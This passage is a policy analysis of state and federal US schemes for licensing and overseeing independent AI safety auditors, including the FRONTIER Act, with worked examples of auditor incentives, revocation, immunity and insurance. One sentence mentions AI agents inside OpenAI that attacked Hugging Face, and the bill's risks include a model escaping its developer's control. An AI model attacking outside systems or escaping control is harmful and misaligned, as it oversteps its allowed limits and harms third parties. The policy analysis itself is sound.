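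Annual registration fees go into a fund for administering AB 1405, and the agency can spend the money only with the legislature's approval. The fees can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier draft would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If the enacted law cost the same and 500 auditors split the cost equally, each would pay $10,000 to $20,000 a year. With 50 auditors, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000, which could drive out small firms and academics. The state could avoid this by covering part of the cost from general taxation.

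### Connecticut's pilot for five verifiers

Connecticut's governor signed the Act Concerning Online Safety on 11 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The bill, as the state Senate amended it in April, sets up a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five independent verifiers to assess whether AI models follow best practice for preventing injury, property damage, privacy violations and other harms (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, 2026). The provision takes effect on 1 July 2027, and the pilot ends on 30 June 2030.

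Applicants for the pilot, such as Harrow, must define safety themselves. For each risk it wants to assess, Harrow must propose an acceptable level of risk, ways to measure it, target figures and a plan for checking that verified models keep meeting those targets. It must also submit its staff's qualifications and its conflict-of-interest policies. This could produce clearer standards than California's criteria, because Harrow must commit to numbers that others can check.

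It could also encourage developers to shop for the most lenient verifier. Suppose Harrow proposes that a chatbot may give a dangerous answer to at most 1 in 10,000 test questions from distressed users, while a rival proposes 1 in 1,000. A chatbot that gives 5 dangerous answers in 10,000 would fail Harrow's test but pass the rival's. The department can prevent this by rejecting the weaker target, since it must agree on minimum standards with every verifier it approves. The limit of five verifiers won't prevent shopping, because a developer could still try all five.

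Each verifier must share data with the state's Attorney General and report to that office every year. It must also reassess a model after a material change, such as new training data or a new use, which addresses the problem of outdated certificates. The department can suspend or revoke a verifier's approval if its process is ineffective or misleading, if it isn't independent, or if it breaks its agreement with the state. It can also do so if a serious flaw in the verifier's methods results in a verified model causing the harm that the verifier was supposed to prevent. This last ground raises *L*, the verifier's loss from a false pass, but only for harms that happen and can be traced to the model.

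A developer can use its verification as evidence when a private person sues over an injury or property damage, if the case concerns a risk the verifier had approval to assess. It loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a required correction. It can't use the verification against the Attorney General or a state agency. California's SB 813 doesn't exclude cases brought by the state, so an audit there could help a developer in more kinds of lawsuit.

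The research office mentions no funding for the pilot and no rule on who pays the verifiers. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, at most 18 months after it begins. That may be long enough to see whether any companies take part and whether verifiers can measure what they promised to, but it is too short to learn much about rare disasters.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a California analysis from July, summarises Illinois SB 315 as that state's legislature passed it. The bill applies to developers of large foundation models if the developer's annual revenue is more than $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework and hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. The audits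 will begin in 2028 at the earliest.

The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, so Harrow has a legal basis to demand the minutes of a release meeting if Northgate withholds them. The auditor's report must explain its methods, name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Unlike in California, Northgate can't hide a bad report from the state, because the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can see it. Northgate publishes only a high-level summary.

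The auditor has to decide whether Northgate has "substantially complied". If Northgate kept 19 of its 20 commitments but skipped the biology test, a lenient auditor might still decide that it had complied. The full report would have to describe the skipped test if the auditor considered it a material deviation, but someone who read only Northgate's summary might not learn how serious the omission was.

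The committee's summary describes no qualifications for auditors and no body that approves or inspects them. It says auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which exist for financial auditing but not yet for frontier AI auditing. Harrow could therefore choose a demanding standard or an easy one, and Northgate could choose its auditor on that basis. State officials who read several auditors' reports may notice that one is much weaker than the others, but the summary describes no power to punish the auditor who wrote it.

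### Approval, supervision and money compared

| | California IVOs (SB 813) | California register (AB 1405) | Connecticut pilot | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Optional state designation | Compulsory registration, with no test of ability | State approves up to five verifiers | None described |
| Supervision | Annual report to the agency and legislature | Investigation after a complaint | Annual report and data to the Attorney General | State officials can read audit reports |
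| Payment | Client may pay market rates, whatever the result | Client may pay reasonable compensation | No rule described | No rule described, but auditors disclose conflicts |
| Competence | Agency sets criteria for expertise | Team must have the necessary skills | State reviews methods and qualifications | Auditor must follow accepted standards |
| Sanctions | Suspension or loss of designation | Removal and referral to the Attorney General | Suspension or loss of approval | None described for auditors |
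| Money for supervision | None in the law | Registration fees, if the legislature releases them | None described | None described |

SB 813 and the Connecticut pilot both provide for approving auditors and supervising them afterward, but neither has an identified budget for this. AB 1405 has its own funding but doesn't provide for approving auditors, and its fund can't pay for supervising IVOs under SB 813. None of the laws requires routine inspections of auditors' work like those the PCAOB conducts.

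Illinois requires audits but does not approve the auditors. A developer that has to hire an auditor there could choose an IVO designated by California, and Illinois could later require developers to do so. This would give IVOs more work, since California's own law will create little demand for them. But the first Illinois audits may take place before California has designated any IVOs, and will probably take place before its register opens in 2029. Congress could also pre-empt state audit laws before then.

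### The case for the California laws and the objections

Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, call the law the first state framework of its kind, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. The office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary and flexible, and argues that California had to act because the federal government had not. Another supporter, the Alliance for Secure AI, told the Assembly committee that experts should be able to update technical rules, because rules written into a statute could be obsolete before they take effect. That is a good reason to leave methods out of the law, but it doesn't explain why the law also omits inspections.

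Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, compares AI audits to the financial audits that investors rely on. The advocacy group Oakland Privacy argued more modestly that a register would help companies find auditors. The enacted law fits Oakland Privacy's argument better, because the register will list available auditors without indicating how good they are.

Most of the opposition came from trade associations, and some of it concerned provisions that lawmakers later removed. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven commissioners could not have enough expertise to set standards for every use of AI. TechNet, which represents technology companies, objected that California, Connecticut and Ohio were developing systems that might conflict. SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring the agency to follow existing standards where practicable and to accept reports that companies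 prepared for similar requirements. Connecticut must consider recognising other states' verifiers.

The Business Software Alliance called AI auditing immature, with too few standards, rules of conduct and resources. This is largely true, but it is a stronger argument against requiring audits than against registering auditors. The Chamber, TechNet and two other groups made a similar complaint in their letter against AB 1405 and said auditors needed credentials, independence and consequences for misconduct. The Assembly committee took this as evidence that California's earlier audit proposals had failed because there was no system for overseeing auditors. As of July 2026, the California legislature had removed audit requirements from several bills, and no California bill with such a requirement had become law.

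OpenAI and Anthropic supported both California bills. They had reason to, since neither law requires them to hire an auditor and an audit may help them in court. But both companies also supported the compulsory audits in Illinois, so expense can't have been their only concern. In June Anthropic had proposed that the law require independent evaluation of frontier developers and let evaluators publish their criticisms. It also suggested exploring licences for evaluators, and paying them from government or pooled funds so that they wouldn't depend on any one developer. California adopted a form of optional approval but left developers to choose and pay their auditors.

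## The FRONTIER Act and federal licences for verifiers

California will approve some AI auditors but won't require developers to hire them. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire federally licensed verifiers. The bill adapts an older idea called regulatory markets.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes two problems with existing ways of regulating AI. (Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark works for Anthropic, which such a market would regulate.) The first problem is technical. Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn laws into detailed requirements for AI, so they have left much of this work to standards bodies such as ISO. Most of the people on ISO's technical committees work for companies that will adopt the standards.

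This creates a second, democratic problem. Few people mind if engineers decide how to stop a boiler from exploding, because everyone agrees on the goal. But ISO and IEC have also published a document on bias in AI, and democracies normally leave questions about discrimination to legislators, judges and juries.

Hadfield and Clark propose that a government set the outcome it wants and license private regulators to achieve it by their own methods. The outcome could be a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. An earlier version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), distinguishes this from self-regulation because the government, not the company, sets the outcome.

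Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better testing tools. That should work where the government can measure the outcome. For example, it can count fraudulent transactions every month and quickly identify a private regulator whose banks have too many. But there is no such count for the biological attacks that a model might one day make possible. If the government can't tell which regulators are succeeding, they may end up competing on price and leniency, as Chile's car inspection stations seem to have done.

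### Rewarding verifiers for vigilance

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, used game theory to study how a government should reward private regulators. In their model, a regulator first decides whether to invest in good tests. AI companies see its decision and then choose whether to develop AI safely. In their main example, a good regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and a poor one never does, but good tests reduce the regulator's profit by 1 unit.

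In the model, paying regulators a government bounty for every unsafe company they catch fails to keep companies safe. Companies behave safely when they face a good regulator, which then has nobody to catch and can't recover the cost of its tests. Regulators learn to stop investing, and companies go back to being unsafe.

What Bova and colleagues call a "vigilant incentive" works better. The government pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that missed unsafe behaviour. If the payment is 1.2 units, a good regulator with safe clients comes out 0.2 units ahead of a poor one whose clients are unsafe. In general, good tests are worth buying when

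*g* > *D* / (1 − *q*²),

where *g* is the payment, *D* is the profit a regulator gives up by using good tests, and *q* is the chance that a poor regulator catches an unsafe company. (The square apparently arises because companies compete in pairs, and the regulator keeps its payment only if it catches both.) If a poor regulator catches nobody, the payment only has to exceed *D*.

This result depends on the government discovering every fault a regulator missed. If it discovered only one in ten, a regulator that caught nobody would keep its payment 90% of the time, and the payment would have to exceed ten times *D*. Bova and colleagues accept that vigilant incentives need a government that can monitor AI companies itself. Private regulators therefore don't remove the need for public expertise.

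Even with vigilant incentives, some regulators in the simulations became complacent once their clients behaved safely. A government regulator with equally good tests deterred more unsafe behaviour, but it also slowed more companies whose risks were worth taking. The simulations had 50 regulators and 50 companies, far more than frontier AI has, and left out collusion between them, so they are more useful for showing why bounties can fail than for predicting how well a real market would work.

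### An annual audit and a continuing assessment

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The bill creates two outside checks.

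| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
| Question | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are its framework and practices good enough? |
| Who can do it | A competent third party, without a licence | An independent verification organisation (IVO) with a federal licence |
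| Frequency | Every year | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |
| Who gets the report | The developer, which sends officials a redacted copy | The government and the developer at the same time |
| Payment | Can't depend on the result | No rule in the bill |

The compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting people who understand frontier safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

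The largest developers need both checks. If Northgate were one of them, the bill wouldn't stop it from hiring Harrow for both, and Harrow would then risk losing two fees by being strict.

The IVO has to judge whether Northgate's precautions achieve an "acceptable" level of risk, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and one expert puts the chance that it causes a $1 trillion disaster at 1%. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. Another competent expert could easily put the chance at 10%, which would raise the expected loss to $100 billion, and the model would fail.

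Private verifiers would also have to weigh lives against economic gains, which is the kind of choice that Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to make. Unless the regulations define "acceptable" more precisely, the bill will leave much of that choice to them.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but points out gaps in its coverage. The IVO requirement applies only to developers that exceed both the spending and revenue thresholds, so a company that has spent well over $10 billion but has no revenue yet would escape it. The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The government could raise that number but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

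### How a verifier gets and loses its licence

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs. Harrow's application would have to include a plan that sets out its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, and how it will recommend corrections and check that developers make them. It would also have to name its subcontractors and describe its staff's technical qualifications.

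To grant the licence, the Under Secretary must find that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models Harrow assesses reach an acceptable level of risk. This standard is much more demanding than California's list of matters for an agency to consider. Taken literally, it may be impossible to meet, because no known test can ensure that a frontier model is safe. The Under Secretary will probably have to accept the best available methods. Expert panels on particular risks would advise on licences, so a biologist could object if Harrow proposed the wrong biology test.

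Harrow must also show that it is independent of the AI industry, which is hard when most of its income comes from that industry. The regulations must cover conflicts of interest and require IVOs to report where their money comes from, but the bill doesn't limit how much can come from one client.

The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke Harrow's licence after finding that its plan was misleading, that it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, or that it is no longer independent. Obsolete methods and failure to carry out an IVO's legal duties are also grounds for revocation.

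Harrow can also lose its licence if models it verified failed to reach an acceptable level of risk. It can keep the licence if it reported the fault and recommended an adequate correction, and the models failed because Northgate didn't make that correction. This is close to a vigilant incentive, since Harrow keeps its business unless it misses something. Harrow might try to protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, but a vague warning wouldn't be enough because the recommended correction has to be adequate.

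The Under Secretary must revoke a licence after making one of these findings, but an official who feared losing one of only three IVOs could avoid making the finding. Financial supervisors have faced the same problem with the largest audit firms.

The timetable could make a shortage worse. The Under Secretary has 180 days after the bill becomes law to write the licensing rules. Developers then have a year from the first licence granted to an IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement". A single IVO with room for one client would start that year for every developer that already qualified as very large. If no other IVO qualified in time, the Under Secretary would face pressure to license weaker applicants.

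The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would report to Congress every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity, barriers to entry and their independence from the industry. Congress could learn of a shortage from these reports, but the bill doesn't let the GAO postpone the deadline. The first report is due a year after the bill becomes law, when the market may have barely begun.

### Reports, referrals and repeat assessments

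Harrow would have a legal right of access to unredacted records, staff, systems and other information it reasonably needs. It would have to assess models that Northgate uses only internally as well as those it releases. Including internal models matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI.

Harrow sends each report to the Under Secretary and Northgate at the same time, so Northgate can't hide an unfavourable one from the government the way New York employers could. Northgate could still pressure Harrow before then, because the bill doesn't stop Harrow from showing it a draft.

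After receiving the report, Northgate has 14 days to tell Harrow how it will respond to the recommended corrections. Harrow then has seven days to give its opinion on whether the response is enough, and Northgate must send that opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the report. If Harrow later decides that a favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days, which addresses the problem of outdated certificates.

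If Harrow decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can order Northgate to stop developing or using the model, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Breaking such an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

The government has less power over serious faults that aren't yet emergencies. Northgate can be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to submit its response, but the bill sets no specific penalty for a response that Harrow considers inadequate. Fathom (2026), the non-profit behind California's IVO law, welcomed the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix faults early. The Under Secretary's regulations must specify when corrective action is mandatory, which might partly fill this gap.

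The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. This would allow back-checks, which none of the state laws provides for. But the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to order these extra assessments, or require that a different IVO carry them out.

The FRONTIER Act also includes no money for supervising IVOs. The fees it authorises cover only the cost of registering developers. According to King, an earlier draft gave CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, a role in the IVO system and authorised $100 million a year for it. A tenth of that would pay for ten repeat assessments a year at Brundage and colleagues' minimum price for an AAL-2 audit.

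Harrow may subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, such as a biology laboratory, but stays fully responsible for the report. The laboratory must follow the same rules as Harrow on qualifications, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This would let Harrow use scarce experts without employing them all.

### Who chooses and pays the verifier

Northgate would choose its own IVO. The bill bans payment that depends on the result in its section on compliance audits, but its section on IVOs has no rule on fees. Unless the regulations added one, Northgate might be able to offer Harrow a bonus for a favourable assessment. The regulations would probably forbid this, since they must address conflicts of interest, and Harrow's lead assessor must certify that it has none.

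Banning bonuses would still leave Northgate free to hire someone else next year. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, says it focuses on a "handful" of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If only five companies needed an IVO, any IVO that Northgate refused to hire would lose a fifth of its potential clients. Bova and colleagues also expect that if the market sets fees, companies will pay more to regulators who seem likely to judge them favourably.

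This is the main objection in AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law & AI has republished. It argues that letting developers select and pay their verifiers gives those verifiers a financial reason to lower their standards. (The essay says that California's SB 813 failed, but Newsom signed it in September without the liability shield that the essay describes.)

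King replies that IVOs will have reputations to protect and can lose their licences for biased or careless work. He argues that developers will avoid an IVO known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer could also call a thorough IVO slow and expensive. A concern for their reputation among developers encourages IVOs to serve developers well, but the public needs IVOs to have a reason to find faults.

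Loss of a licence is a better answer to the objection, because the government decides whether to revoke it and revocation could end an IVO's business. Fathom likewise emphasises that the government can revoke a licence when a verifier's work proves inadequate in practice. How well this deters leniency depends on how the government learns of bad work.

### Revocation and immunity when disasters are rare

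Suppose again that a strict report has a 50% chance of costing Harrow $4 million of Northgate's business, an expected loss of $2 million. If its licence were revoked, Harrow would lose its whole business, worth $50 million.

If Harrow's mistake would be exposed only by a catastrophe, and there is a 1% chance of one, the expected cost of leniency is $500,000. Leniency is therefore more profitable than strictness, even though the penalty is 12.5 times the value of the client. The expected costs of leniency and strictness are equal when the chance of discovery is 4%.

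The Under Secretary could change this without waiting for a disaster, because a model can fail to reach an acceptable level of risk before it harms anyone. If the government repeated one assessment in ten and each repeat caught half of the missed faults, these repeats alone would create a 5% chance of discovery. The expected cost of leniency would rise to at least $2.5 million, and honesty would be cheaper. Revocation is therefore a strong deterrent only if the government regularly uses its power to order repeat assessments.

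The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits. If a model that Harrow assessed causes a catastrophe, Harrow is immune from suit as long as it was licensed at the time of the assessment. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that results from Harrow's "willful misconduct". The victim needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. If Harrow acted consistently with its legal duties and the government's guidelines, the court can't find wilful misconduct.

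Someone whose factory was destroyed in a cyberattack therefore couldn't sue Harrow, even if Harrow had deliberately lied about the model. They could still sue Northgate, which gets no such immunity. The bill forbids Harrow from knowingly misleading anyone in a report but sets no fine for doing so, so the main penalty for a dishonest IVO is revoking its licence.

This immunity goes further than the safe harbour Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors who follow good practice, because it protects even an IVO that carelessly forgot to read the logs of Northgate's biology test.

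For a small, uninsured verifier, however, immunity adds little to the incentive to be lenient. If Harrow has another $10 million in assets that victims could claim, removing its immunity would raise its possible loss from $50 million to $60 million. With a 1% chance of discovery, the expected cost of leniency would rise by only $100,000. Liability would have more effect on a large accounting firm with billions to lose, or on a verifier with enough insurance that its insurer would check its work.

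### Liability insurance as an alternative

The AI Frontiers essay proposes requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance instead of letting them hire their own verifiers. The insurer would assess the developer's safety and risk its own money on that assessment.

Suppose an insurance policy covers Northgate for up to $1 billion, and a fault in Northgate's safeguards raises the annual chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The insurer's expected claims rise from $1 million to $10 million a year. If the insurer misses the fault, it will undercharge Northgate by about $9 million a year, which gives it a reason to hire a strict assessor. It could also offer Northgate a lower premium for fixing the fault.

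The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) compares this with car insurers' discounts for safe driving. Compulsory cover would also guarantee victims at least some compensation. Another essay from the institute uses the example of fire insurance. Fireproofing one house also protects the neighbours, so its owner has too little reason to pay for it. A company that insures the whole street gains from every fire it prevents, so it may encourage more fireproofing than the owners would choose.

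An insurer would still need someone who understood frontier models. If the insurer hired Harrow, Northgate could no longer punish Harrow directly for a strict report, though it could look for a less demanding insurer. A federal licence could help insurers find competent assessors, so the two proposals are compatible. But the bill's immunity would apparently stop an insurer from suing Harrow to recover the cost of a catastrophe if Harrow had carelessly missed the risk.

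Insurance works less well for rare disasters than for car accidents or house fires. A car insurer that charges too little finds out within a year or two. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year, an insurer has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of going ten years without a claim. During that time, a careless insurer could look more efficient than its careful rivals and take their customers.

The policy limit weakens the incentive further. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and the policy pays $1 billion, the insurer bears 1% of the loss. Reducing the annual chance from 1% to 0.1% would save the insurer $9 million a year and society $900 million. A safeguard that achieved this for $50 million a year would be worthwhile for society, but the insurer wouldn't gain enough to pay for it. Raising the limit to $100 billion would fix this in theory, but few insurers, if any, could pay such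 a claim.

Insurers are also wary of much smaller AI risks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators to let them limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. Another insurer, Mosaic, said insurers see AI as too much of a "black box". If the law required insurance that nobody would sell, developers would have to stop work or the government would have to provide the cover.

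CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* blames insurers' reluctance mainly on a lack of information about which models their customers use and whether the promised safeguards exist. CSIS says cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way of verifying customers' security.

That evidence mostly concerns businesses that use AI. An insurer with a few frontier developers as clients could demand much better access as a condition of cover, and a law requiring insurance would strengthen its position. But the history of cyber insurance suggests that a financial stake alone may not lead insurers to develop good safety tests.

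### State laws and the bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, incident reports, or outside audits and verification. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The sponsors evidently intend it to override existing laws too, despite the word "new".

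Illinois's compulsory audits would therefore probably end. California's register and its IVO law have a better chance of surviving because they mostly impose duties on auditors, and the clause protects only developers. But if the federal law displaced SB 53, auditors in California would have fewer state obligations to check. Connecticut's pilot is voluntary and might also survive. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, and regulate how businesses use AI. Their attorneys general could also opt in to receive IVO reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules.

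The bill has no separate start date for overriding state laws, but it would give developers up to a year to hire their first federal compliance auditor. If Congress passed it in early 2028, Illinois could lose its audits several months before any federal audit took place. Congress could avoid the gap by leaving state audits in force until the federal ones began.

The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House referred it to two committees on the day they introduced it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of 9 September. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.
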